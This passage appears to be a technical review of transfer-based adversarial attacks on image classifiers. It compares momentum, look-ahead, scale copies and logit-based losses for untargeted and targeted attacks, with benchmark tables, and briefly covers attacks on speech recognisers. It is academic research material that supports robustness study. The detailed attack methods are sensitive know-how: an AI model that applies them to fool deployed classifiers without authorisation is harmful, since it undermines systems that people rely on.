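The look-ahead made all four attacks worse on average, possibly because it jumped further. Averaging over 20 copies makes successive gradients more alike, so they cancel less in the accumulated gradient. If the program divides gradients by their mean absolute value, this moves the look-ahead point further from the image. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results cast doubt on how much the look-ahead contributed to SI-NI-TI-DIM's 93.5%.

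SIM fared better, raising the average from 83.2% to 89.2% when added to a combination of SID and TIM. All eight victim models showed gains, the largest being on the vision transformer ViT-B, from 64.3% to 75.5%. Scale copies therefore still improve a modern attack, though possibly at five times the computation.

In 2026, Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, tested eight existing attacks from ResNet-50 with 5,000 images, a budget of 16 and ten steps of 2. Their average success rates over eight victims, none of which was the surrogate, included:

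| Attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| TIM | 53.5 |
| SIM | 58.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 63.7 |
| NI-FGSM | 67.7 |
| Admix | 73.2 |
| Variance tuning | 74.5 |
| DIM | 82.9 |

NI-FGSM again leads MI-FGSM by a few points, and DIM again beats SIM. But SIM does worse than MI-FGSM in this benchmark, whereas it did 10 points better in the other 2026 benchmark. In 2022, Zhao's group tested each attack with only its core algorithm, so SIM ran without momentum. This benchmark takes its settings from a later one by the same group. If SIM ran without momentum here too, that would explain the reversal.

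Season splits each gradient into coarse and fine patterns and accumulates them separately. It adds 16.0 points to SIM and 15.5 to TIM, but only 1.4 to NI-FGSM and 1.0 to DIM. If the SIM and TIM baselines had no momentum, some of their large gains would come from the momentum that Season adds.

The absolute rates also differ between the two 2026 studies. Both used ResNet-50, a budget of 16 and ten steps, but MI-FGSM fooled MobileNet v2 on 53.4% of images in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 76.7% in *Season*. Step size probably explains little of this, because MI-FGSM averaged 65.8% in a smaller *Season* test with steps of 1.6. The images differ, and the ResNet-50 weights may differ too. Wang and colleagues note that recent weights for this network were trained with stronger image augmentation and are more robust.

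### Which defences still hold

Combined attacks defeat many defences that withstand MI-FGSM. Zhou and colleagues used SID with SIM and TIM to make adversarial images on four ordinary networks, then tested them on eight defences. The attack succeeded on 97.3% of images against HGD, 96.7% against random resizing and padding, 93.8% against JPEG compression, 82.2% against randomised smoothing and 70.6% against DiffPure.

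The adversarially trained model from Wong, Rice and Kolter was the most robust by a clear margin, with an attack success rate of 57.2%. If its clean error was again about 38%, the attack fooled roughly 30% of the images the model would otherwise have classified correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, the highest untargeted rate on this model was 70.8%, achieved by DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients match the distribution of the image data more closely.

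## What the techniques achieve in targeted attacks

The success rates in the previous sections count any wrong label as a success, but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the specific wrong label the attacker chose. Researchers have tested momentum, the look-ahead and scale copies far less often in targeted attacks. Momentum and scale copies still raise the success rate, but it often stays low.

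### One label out of a thousand

An untargeted attack succeeds when at least one wrong class has a higher logit than the true class $y$:

$$\max_{j\neq y} z_j > z_y$$

A targeted attack with the target label $y^*$ succeeds only when that label beats all the others:

$$z_{y^*} > z_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq y^*$$

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a targeted attack must raise the target's logit above 999 others, while an untargeted attack only needs one wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's. Suppose a victim model gives a photograph of a husky a logit of 10 for husky, 9 for wolf and 1 for teapot. An untargeted attack can succeed by adding 2 to the wolf logit. If the target is teapot, the attack has to add more than 9 to the teapot logit, and it fails if the victim labels the image a wolf.

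Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted success rate for a set of images can't exceed the untargeted rate, but it can be anywhere below that. For example, an attack that made the victim model output random labels would have an untargeted success rate of 99.9% and a targeted rate of 0.1%.

The targeted rate is a useful measure because a victim model's ordinary mistakes hardly affect it. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, errors on clean images probably inflate the untargeted rates on the adversarially trained model, but eight of the nine targeted input transformation attacks make it predict the chosen label on at most 0.2% of images.

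The algorithms need only a small change. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the true one, so targeted MI-FGSM accumulates gradients of $J(x_t,y^*)$ and subtracts its steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

### Targeted images from a single surrogate

Liu and colleagues tested targeted transfer on ImageNet in November 2016. They chose 100 images that all five of their networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) classified correctly. For each image they picked by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They then attacked one network with 100 iterations of the Adam optimiser and measured the "matching rate", which is how often each of the other networks gave the target label.

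The surrogate gave the target label to every image, but the victim did so for an average of 1.6% of images across the 20 surrogate-victim pairs, with a range of 0% to 4%. Untargeted images changed by about the same amount, a root mean square of roughly 23 levels per pixel value, fooled the victims 80% of the time on average.

With 100 images, each percentage point in the matching rate is one image, so the differences between pairs mean little. Across all pairs, the victims gave the target label in 31 of 2,000 tests, whereas random labels would match in about two. The target label therefore transfers occasionally, but too rarely to be of much use. Larger perturbations didn't help. Even when Liu and colleagues counted a match if the target was among the victim's top five labels, the highest rate was 10%.

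One-step attacks usually failed to produce the target label even on the surrogate. Liu and colleagues suggest that they fail because they can only move the image along a single line, which passes through the regions of very few labels. For one image, they plotted the labels each network assigned on a plane through the image, spanned by the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels on that plane.

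Attacking four networks at once worked much better, though the perturbations were also larger, at about 30 levels. The matching rate on the fifth network was 38% to 46% when it was a ResNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. Each ResNet victim had two other ResNets among its surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related surrogates. The lower rates for those two are therefore probably a better guide to attacks on an unfamiliar architecture.

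Liu and colleagues also submitted targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service. They judged the returned labels by eye because the service doesn't use ImageNet's classes. Of the images made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true one, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Both figures in each pair come from the same images, so the untargeted rate is a poor guide to the targeted one.

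### Momentum with six surrogates

Dong and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, considered it impossible to transfer targeted attacks from a single ImageNet model, and tested momentum in this setting only with several surrogates. They averaged the logits of six of their seven networks, attacked the average for 20 steps with μ = 1, and used the seventh network as the victim. The perturbation budget was 48, three times that of their untargeted experiments.

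The test was run once under the maximum norm and once under the L2 norm. The table shows the percentage of images that the victim model classified as the target label.

| Victim | Iterative, max. norm | With momentum, max. norm | Iterative, L2 norm | With momentum, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 17.8 | 21.0 |
| Inception v4 | 7.0 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7.3 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 21.7 |
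| ResNet v2, 152 layers | 3.3 | 11.4 | 9.2 | 17.4 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

Under the maximum norm, momentum roughly doubles the success rate on the three Inception victims and more than triples it on the ResNet. The gain is between 8.1 and 8.8 percentage points on all four, and it is relatively largest on the ResNet because I-FGSM had its lowest success rate there. Even with momentum, the attack fails on more than four fifths of the images for every victim, although six surrogates classified over 99% of the images as the target class and the budget was generous.

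Momentum helps less under the L2 norm, where it adds 3 to 8 points on the normally trained victims. Even without momentum, the iterative attack succeeds at least about twice as often under this norm as under the maximum norm. By contrast, momentum added 26 to 28 points under both norms in the untargeted tests from Inception v3 to Inception v4.

On the ensemble adversarially trained victims, momentum makes no practical difference under either norm. A fivefold rise from 0.1% to 0.5% amounts to four more images in a thousand. Momentum does help against these models in untargeted attacks. When Dong and colleagues ran the untargeted attack with six surrogates, the same number of steps and a budget of only 16, momentum raised the success rate from 18.6% to 37.6% on ens3, from 18.7% to 40.3% on ens4 and from 9.9% to 23.3% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Dong and colleagues call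 targeted attacks on such models an open issue.

### The targeted track of the 2017 competition

TSAIL, the team that won the untargeted track of the NIPS 2017 contest with MI-FGSM, also won the targeted track, against 64 other submissions. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the defences gave TSAIL's images the target label 40.2% of the time. The runner-up scored 36.9%, and the organisers' best baseline, an iterative attack with 20 steps and no momentum, scored 20.0%.

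The score of 40% with a budget of at most 16 is probably so much better than 17.6% with a budget of 48 because the rules differed. Dong and colleagues never used the victim as a surrogate, whereas attackers in the contest could guess which public networks the defenders would build on and use those as surrogates. TSAIL did this deliberately. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted attacks, so it attacked several commonly used networks directly and gave most of the weight to Inception v3 and the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The organisers had supplied the latter as a baseline defence.

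The score therefore probably includes many hits on defences that resembled one of the surrogates. The organisers didn't publish worst-case scores for this track because every targeted attack failed every time against at least one defence.

Unlike standard MI-FGSM, TSAIL's targeted entry divided each gradient by its standard deviation, then rounded the accumulated total to a whole number between −2 and 2 instead of taking its sign. A pixel with a small total could therefore stay unchanged, while one with a large total could move twice as far as it would under the sign rule. The baseline lacked these changes as well as momentum, so the entry's lead over it can't be attributed to momentum alone.

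### Scale copies, Admix and enhanced momentum

Lin and colleagues introduced NI-FGSM and SIM as untargeted attacks and reported no targeted results for either. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) provide some of the missing results in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. They attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 on the usual 1,000 images, which come with target labels.

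Their baseline already combines momentum, random resizing and padding (DIM) and a smoothed gradient (TIM). It runs for 300 steps and maximises the target's logit instead of using cross-entropy, two changes that, as Gu and colleagues recount, researchers had found in 2021 to improve targeted transfer greatly. In a test of combined attacks, Wei and colleagues added scale copies, Admix or enhanced momentum to it. They list the baseline and the combinations in separate tables, but with the same surrogate, loss and number of steps. The success rates in percent were:

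| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.8 | 62.8 | 9.6 | 1 |
| With scale copies | 85.7 | 69.0 | 35.8 | 5 |
| With Admix | 89.1 | 75.7 | 42.1 | 15 |
| With enhanced momentum | 71.0 | 64.6 | 5.0 | 11 |

The last column assumes the settings of the original papers. Wei and colleagues say only that each of the three additions needs at least five passes through the network per step.

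Scale copies add 14 points on DenseNet-121, 6 on VGG-16 and 26 on Inception v3, where they nearly quadruple the success rate. Admix, which includes the same scale factors, adds another 3 to 7 points. These gains are much larger than the usual variation between runs. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports five-run averages of 71.8%, 62.4% and 10.9% for the same baseline, which differ from Wei and colleagues' figures by little more than a point.

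The extra computation probably accounts for part of the gain, but it can't account for all of it, because enhanced momentum uses more gradients than scale copies and brings no overall improvement here. It raises the success rate by 2 points on VGG-16, lowers it by 1 on DenseNet-121 and halves it on Inception v3. In the untargeted benchmark, with the same surrogate, enhanced momentum beat MI-FGSM by 27 points on convolutional victims. The baseline's random resizing may already provide much of the smoothing that the sampled points are supposed to add, but Wei and colleagues don't test this.

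Five scale copies on ResNet-50 alone did better than the baseline run on three surrogates at once when the victim was DenseNet-121 or Inception v3, but much worse when it was VGG-16. Wei and colleagues tested the three-surrogate baseline on the fourth model each time, which gave 82.3% on DenseNet-121, 82.2% on VGG-16 and 29.1% on Inception v3. In the untargeted benchmark, by contrast, four different networks were clearly more useful than five scale copies of one image.

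All of these gains are for ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the choice of surrogate matters greatly. With Inception v3, the surrogate in most of the untargeted studies, the same 300-step baseline reached only 2.8% on ResNet-50, 5.0% on DenseNet-121 and 3.9% on VGG-16. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reached between 0.7% and 13.7%. Wei and colleagues did not add scale copies to these weaker attacks, so it's unclear whether the copies would make them effective.

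Neither Wei and colleagues nor the 2026 benchmark compares NI-FGSM with MI-FGSM in a targeted attack. The result for enhanced momentum can't replace that comparison, because the method does more than look ahead. All the attacks in the table above use momentum, so the table can't show how much momentum itself improves targeted attacks. The evidence for that comes from Dong and colleagues' experiment.

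### The targeted tables of the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16. Their tables don't show what any of the three techniques contributes, because they have no rows for I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM or scale copies alone, and most of the attacks use momentum by default.

OPS and four other input transformation attacks appear in both sets of tables, and their untargeted results predict their targeted ones poorly. L2T learns which transformations to combine at each step, DeCoWA warps the image, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, and STM mixes it with a restyled version. The table gives the average success rate in percent over the twelve victim models, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

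| Attack | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPS | 90.4 | 33.8 |
| L2T | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| DeCoWA | 72.9 | 17.4 |
| BSR | 71.9 | 17.2 |
| STM | 70.9 | 10.7 |

The last four attacks are within 4 points of each other in the untargeted test, but L2T's targeted rate is five times STM's. OPS leads the untargeted test by 16 points but trails L2T by 19 in the targeted one.

Wang and colleagues' commentary doesn't always match these numbers. They name Everywhere, an attack designed for targeted use, as the best in this category, but its published average is 41.3%, against 56.6% for L2T (both including the surrogate). Their statement that all the attacks have limited effect on defences is true of most, which stay below 3% on every defence except the denoising network HGD, but not of OPS. Its targeted success rate is 36% to 70% on the five defences and only 20% to 27% on the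 three ordinary convolutional victims. It would be surprising if defended models were really easier to steer towards a chosen label, so this result needs an independent check.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the setup. The benchmark's version of the logit attack, also with ResNet-50 and 300 steps, reaches 22.8% on VGG-16 and 19.4% on Inception v3, while Wei and colleagues' baseline reached 62.8% and 9.6%. Even the surrogate assigns the target label to only 57.2% of the benchmark's attacked images. Different ResNet-50 weights may be responsible, or the benchmark may have left out some of the baseline's other components.

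The basic ensemble attack is the closest the benchmark comes to plain momentum. The untargeted version fooled the nine models outside the ensemble on 52.2% of images. The targeted version made those nine models predict the chosen label on an average of 0.3% of images, although three of the four surrogate networks predicted it on about 99%.

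## Why the gains are limited in targeted attacks

The shrinking gradient of the cross-entropy loss can't be the main reason targeted attacks transfer poorly with MI-FGSM, because MI-FGSM ignores the gradient's size. Early explanations blamed this loss, whose gradient does shrink as the surrogate assigns the target label a higher probability.

### The gradient of the targeted loss

Let $z_*$ and $p_*$ be the logit and the probability of the target label. The loss that a targeted attack lowers is

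$$J = -\log p_* = -z_* + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the logarithm on the right is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j - \nabla z_*$$

The target label is itself part of the sum, with weight $p_*$. Taking it out leaves

$$\nabla J = (1-p_*)\Big[\sum_{j\neq *} q_j \nabla z_j - \nabla z_*\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_*}$$

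The weights $q_j$ add up to 1, so the first term in the brackets is a weighted mean of the rival classes' gradients. An attack that steps against $\nabla J$ raises the target's logit and lowers the logits of the rival classes, mainly the strongest ones.

The factor $1-p_*$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to labels other than the target. With only one other label, the factor is 0.12 when the target's logit leads by 2 and 0.000045 when the lead is 10. This shrinkage is a problem only in targeted attacks, because the equivalent factor grows in untargeted ones.

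Write $d$ for the expression in brackets. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the total, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{(1-p_*)\,d}{\|(1-p_*)\,d\|_1} = \frac{d}{\|d\|_1}$$

The factor $1-p_*$ also cancels in I-FGSM, because $(1-p_*)\,d$ has the same sign as $d$. Its shrinking therefore can't explain weak transfer in either attack. The remaining possible explanations are the direction $d$ and the precision with which a program computes it.

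A program that stores $p_*$ as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1 once $1-p_*$ falls below about 0.00000003. With one rival, this happens at a lead of about 17. The target's term in the computed gradient then becomes zero, while the rivals' terms stay nonzero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1. The attack would then lower the rivals without raising the target. Cross-entropy attacks probably seldom reach that lead, since *Logit Margin Matters* gives 10 as an example of the lead at which they level off. In 16-bit arithmetic, though, the rounding would start at a lead of about 8.

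The factor matters again in SIM, because the attack averages the gradients of the scale copies before it normalises them. If the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.999 on the unscaled image and 0.5 on the darkest copy, the factor gives the darkest copy 500 times the weight of the unscaled image. This steers the attack towards the copies on which it has been least successful, which may be useful, but the average then mainly reflects one or two copies instead of five. This problem didn't arise when Wei and colleagues tested scale copies, because they attacked the target's logit directly.

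### Old gradients that outvote new ones

In *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) criticize MI-FGSM for rescaling its gradients, because this gives every gradient the same weight, however weak it was. The accumulated total then settles and successive steps become nearly identical, which they call "noise curing". They argue that a fixed direction suits an untargeted attack, which only has to move the image away from the true class. A targeted attack must be able to change direction because it has to find a minimum of the loss for one class.

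As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive steps of a 20-step targeted attack, averaged over ten images, and found that it was very high in the last few steps.

Momentum with μ = 1 would do this even if each normalised gradient were random noise, unrelated to the one before. The accumulated gradient after 20 steps would still share 19 of its 20 terms with the previous one, and for normally distributed noise the expected similarity of the two sign vectors is

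$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\tfrac{19}{20}} \approx 0.86$$

A high similarity is therefore no sign that the gradients have faded or that the attack has found its direction.

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, whose gradient grows as the image approaches the target:

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

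Here $u$ is the vector of logits divided by its L1 norm, and $v$ has a value just under 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. Since $v$ lies almost on the surface of the unit ball, the denominator becomes very small as $u$ approaches $v$.

If the attack normalised these gradients, their growth would have no more effect than the shrinking did. But the algorithm in Li and colleagues' paper adds the raw gradients to the total. If they grow by 5% per step, a gradient from ten steps ago counts for about 60% as much as the newest, just as it would if the gradients were equal in size and μ were 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving old gradients less weight, and running ordinary MI-FGSM with a smaller μ would show how much.

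At 20 steps, replacing cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance raised the average targeted success rate from 29.1% to 35.9%. Adding a triplet loss, which pushes the image away from its true class, raised it to 38.0%. These attacks used random resizing and padding with a budget of 16. The images were crafted against five normally trained networks together and tested on a sixth.

### Momentum and look-ahead over 300 steps

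Later targeted attacks often run for 300 steps, usually still with μ = 1, so the last gradient makes up 1/300 of the accumulated total. If the gradients at one pixel have averaged +0.5 for the first 100 steps, they must average −0.5 for another 100 before the total changes sign. Until then, clipping holds the pixel at the edge of the budget.

A long memory also reduces the noise from random resizing, because each gradient comes from a different version of the image and has errors specific to that version. Averaging 300 unrelated errors shrinks them by a factor of about 17. With μ = 0.9, the attack would react faster but average over only about ten versions.

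The Nesterov look-ahead has no such advantage, and its jump can keep growing as long as the attack runs. With steps of size 2, if the program divides gradients by their mean absolute value, the average jump before the last step can reach 598 levels, more than twice the range of pixel values. Even if the gradients had unrelated signs, the jump would be about 35 levels. If the program divides by the L1 norm instead, the jump stays below 0.003 levels, which is still too short to matter. An attacker who wanted a useful look-ahead over 300 steps would have to keep the jump at a fixed length or choose a μ well below 1.

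### More steps and a plain logit loss

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that targeted transfer had looked almost impossible largely because researchers stopped their attacks too early. Earlier tests typically ran for 20 steps or fewer, as is usual for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Targeted attacks kept improving for far longer.

They also replaced cross-entropy with a much simpler loss:

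$$J_{logit} = -z_*, \qquad \nabla J_{logit} = -\nabla z_*$$

This loss has no factor that shrinks and no term for the other classes. The experiments compared it with cross-entropy and with Li and colleagues' combined loss on the usual 1,000 images, using a maximum perturbation of 16 and a step size of 2. Every attack used momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient. The table gives targeted success rates in percent after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

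| Surrogate and victim | Cross-entropy | Poincaré and triplet | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 6.7 / 8.3 / 7.7 | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
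| Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the three losses have success rates within 3 points of each other after 20 steps. After 300 steps, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points. The extra steps barely help cross-entropy when the surrogate is VGG-16, and none of the losses transfers well from Inception v3.

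The Poincaré loss also lost its advantage in a test close to Li and colleagues' own, with similar networks as surrogates and victims. After 20 steps, its success rate averaged 56.8%, against 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 steps, it averaged 84.4%, against 87.7% for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy gained 36 points in those 80 steps even though each new gradient made up a smaller share of the total, so the old gradients evidently hadn't stopped the attack from improving.

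Zhao and colleagues attribute the success of the logit loss to its constant gradient. But if a program normalises each gradient, as their formula for MI-FGSM does, differences in gradient size disappear, so the advantage must come from the gradient's direction. Cross-entropy also pushes down the logits of other classes, while the logit loss only raises the target's. Their test of the Carlini and Wagner loss supports this explanation. That loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so its gradient doesn't fade as $p_*$ approaches 1, but it also pushes down the strongest other class. Attacks using it transferred far less well than those using the logit loss, and early in the attack even less well than those using cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

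The constant gradient could still matter in a program that adds up raw gradients, as Li and colleagues' algorithm does, because the late cross-entropy gradients would be too small to change the total. Running both losses with and without normalisation would distinguish between the two explanations.

Zhao and colleagues also tested momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing separately. Random resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone hardly improved on the poor results of the plain iterative attack. Combining all three worked best. They argue that momentum steadies the attack's direction but can't make it point more accurately at a particular class. Momentum gave larger gains in Dong and colleagues' targeted test, probably because the gradient averaged over six surrogates contained more information that held for other networks, which momentum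 could then accumulate.

### The lead over rival classes

The logit loss depends only on the target class's logit, but the victim model predicts whichever class has the highest logit. *Logit Margin Matters* therefore argues that an attack should keep increasing the target's lead over the other classes. It tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the lead grew for a few steps and then levelled off, after which the logits of the target and the other classes fell together. Under the logit loss, the lead kept growing, although the highest logits among the other classes also rose.

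The simplest remedy in the paper divides every logit by a constant temperature $T$ before the softmax. Suppose the target has a logit of 14 and its two rivals have logits of 9 and 8. With ordinary cross-entropy, $1-p_*$ is 0.009 and the rivals' gradients are weighted 73% to 27%. With $T$ = 5, the logits become 2.8, 1.8 and 1.6, $1-p_*$ rises to 0.40 and the weights become 55% and 45%. Normalisation cancels the change in the gradient's size, so in MI-FGSM the temperature matters only because it weights the rivals more evenly.

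At a very high temperature, all 999 rivals on ImageNet have almost the same weight. *Investigating Top k White Box* (2022) found that the logits of a network mostly sum to about zero, for clean and adversarial images alike. If the sum stays at zero when the image changes slightly, the gradients of all the logits sum to zero too, and the mean gradient of the rivals is $-\nabla z_*/999$. The direction is then

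$$d \approx -\tfrac{1}{999}\nabla z_* - \nabla z_* = -\tfrac{1000}{999}\nabla z_*$$

which is the direction of the logit loss. *Logit Margin Matters* reaches the same conclusion from the weights of the network's last layer. The temperature can therefore move the attack gradually from cross-entropy to the logit loss. The table gives the paper's success rates after 300 steps, in percent, averaged over five runs.

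| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 0.5 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 1 | 42.7 | 10.9 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 2 | 67.7 | 27.0 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 5 | 77.8 | 39.4 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 10 | 77.0 | 41.5 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, $T$ = 20 | 74.3 | 40.1 | 13.8 |
| Logit | 71.8 | 37.8 | 13.9 |

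The more an attack concentrates on the strongest rival classes, the worse it transfers. But ignoring those classes, as the logit loss does, isn't best either, at least when the source model is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. With those models, temperatures of 5 to 10 beat the logit loss by a few points.

The paper proposes two further versions. One divides the logits by the gap between the highest two, so the target's lead over the next class is always 1 after this scaling, and $p_*$ can't exceed 0.73. The other maximises the cosine between the surrogate's final features and the target's weights in the last layer. Combining the cosine with a temperature of 5 gave a success rate of 82.4% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the highest for that pair, but only 2.3% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, far below the plain logit loss.

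That dependence on the surrogate is the starting point of Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*. They had worked on the 2023 paper too, and now noted that the spread of the logits differs from network to network, and the size of the lead from image to image. No fixed temperature can suit them all. They divide the logits by

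$$C = \frac{z_{max} - \bar z}{s\,T}$$

where $z_{max}$ is the highest logit and $\bar z$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits for that image. After the division, the highest logit leads the mean by $sT$, however large its lead was before. Weng and colleagues report that this outperforms the earlier calibrations.

Calibration adds less when the attack already transforms its input strongly. The 2023 paper combined it with a method that renders the image onto the surfaces of three-dimensional objects. With ResNet-50 as the source model, the average success rate over nine victim models rose from 53.4% with the logit loss to 55.5% at a temperature of 5 and 57.2% with the gap method. Every version stayed below 2% on two adversarially trained victims.

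### Averaging images instead of gradients

Momentum averages gradients during the attack. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, average the images that the attack produces near its end. Their method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary targeted attack for 160 steps.
2. Choose a middle layer of the surrogate and measure how strongly each of its features raises the target's logit, as an average over randomly masked versions of the image. Do the same for the true label on the clean image, and subtract 0.2 times that result.
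3. Run a few more steps that strengthen the features with positive scores and weaken those with negative ones.
4. Average the images from ten such steps. Each image has 0.8 times the weight of the next.

An earlier method did much the same but kept only the last image. Zeng and colleagues observed that these images tend to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, and wanted to move the image towards the centre. The table compares the two methods' success rates for random targets, in percent, with those of a 200-step attack that has no fine-tuning.

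| Surrogate and victim | Loss | No fine-tuning | Last image only | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 44.9 | 60.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 70.0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 3.9 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Logit | 9.1 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| Inception v3 to DenseNet-121 | Logit | 4.1 | 10.2 | 13.2 |

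In all five rows, fine-tuning itself brings a larger gain than going from the last image to AaF. The latter gain isn't due to averaging alone, because Zeng and colleagues also masked patches instead of single pixels and smoothed the feature scores. Still, AaF helps cross-entropy most, and its ten or so extra steps improve cross-entropy more than 200 extra steps did in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Searching for flat regions during the attack also helps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) added RAP's inner search, with a late start, to targeted attacks that combine momentum, smoothing and random resizing. This improved the average success rate by 14.2%, and by 11.8% when the attack also used scaled copies of the image. RAP changes only how the attack searches the surrogate's loss, so better optimisation can still improve targeted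 transfer, although RAP requires many more gradient computations.

### Features that several models share

An untargeted image only has to damage the evidence the victim model uses for the true class, while a targeted image has to supply evidence for a particular other class that the victim can recognise. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) argues that methods carried over from untargeted attacks can't extract enough of this evidence because they overfit the surrogate and use no information about what images of the target class look like.

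Zhao and colleagues found signs of such evidence when they let an attack change random noise without limit. The resulting images showed visible traces of the target class. They left momentum out of this experiment because it harms transfer in this setting. They conclude that targeted transfer relies on features that many models learn and that people can recognise, whereas untargeted attacks can succeed with faint patterns that mean nothing to a person.

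The choice of target matters a lot, as one would expect on this view. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class that the network ranked second for the clean image, the logit loss succeeded on 83.8% of images and cross-entropy on 89.9%. When they targeted the class ranked last, the rates fell to 52.8% and 25.1%. The second-ranked class probably already shares many features with the image, but its logit also starts much closer to the top, so the attack has a smaller gap to close. The test doesn't separate these two explanations.

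Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested the more general idea that transfer gets harder the more precisely an attack specifies the output. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the victim. The attack had to produce a specified top $k$ labels in order, instead of just one label. The score was the share of the $k$ positions with the specified label, so random ordering would score 10%. The score stayed above 95% on the surrogate for every $k$, but on the victim it fell from over 30% for a single label to nearly 10% as $k$ grew.

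The experiment changes the target's lead along with the precision. Olivier and colleagues gave each of the $k$ labels a random share of the probability and made the surrogate match those shares. On average, the highest share exceeds the second by only $1/k$. In one of their examples, the shares are 0.55, 0.28 and 0.17, and an exact match puts the first label's logit only 0.7 above the second's. With a single label, the lead can grow without limit. The victim may therefore mix up the order simply because the shares are so close. Logit calibration addresses the same weakness, a small lead, in ordinary targeted attacks.

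Their speech experiments don't have this flaw. The attacker adds faint noise to a recording to make a speech recogniser output a chosen text. An earlier study had found no transfer for whole sentences. Olivier and colleagues tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcription. Their attacks transferred in 18% of cases on average between five small recognisers trained identically apart from the random seed.

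Whole sentences did transfer between models with self-supervised pretraining, which learn to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings before they learn to transcribe. Olivier and colleagues made noisy recordings with two such models, used a third to decide when to stop, and tested the recordings on twelve others. The eight with self-supervised pretraining transcribed 20% to 81% of the target words correctly, and the four without it transcribed 6% to 8%. Louder noise raised the rate on seven of the eight and lowered it on all four of the others, so a stronger attack couldn't make up for the difference between the models.

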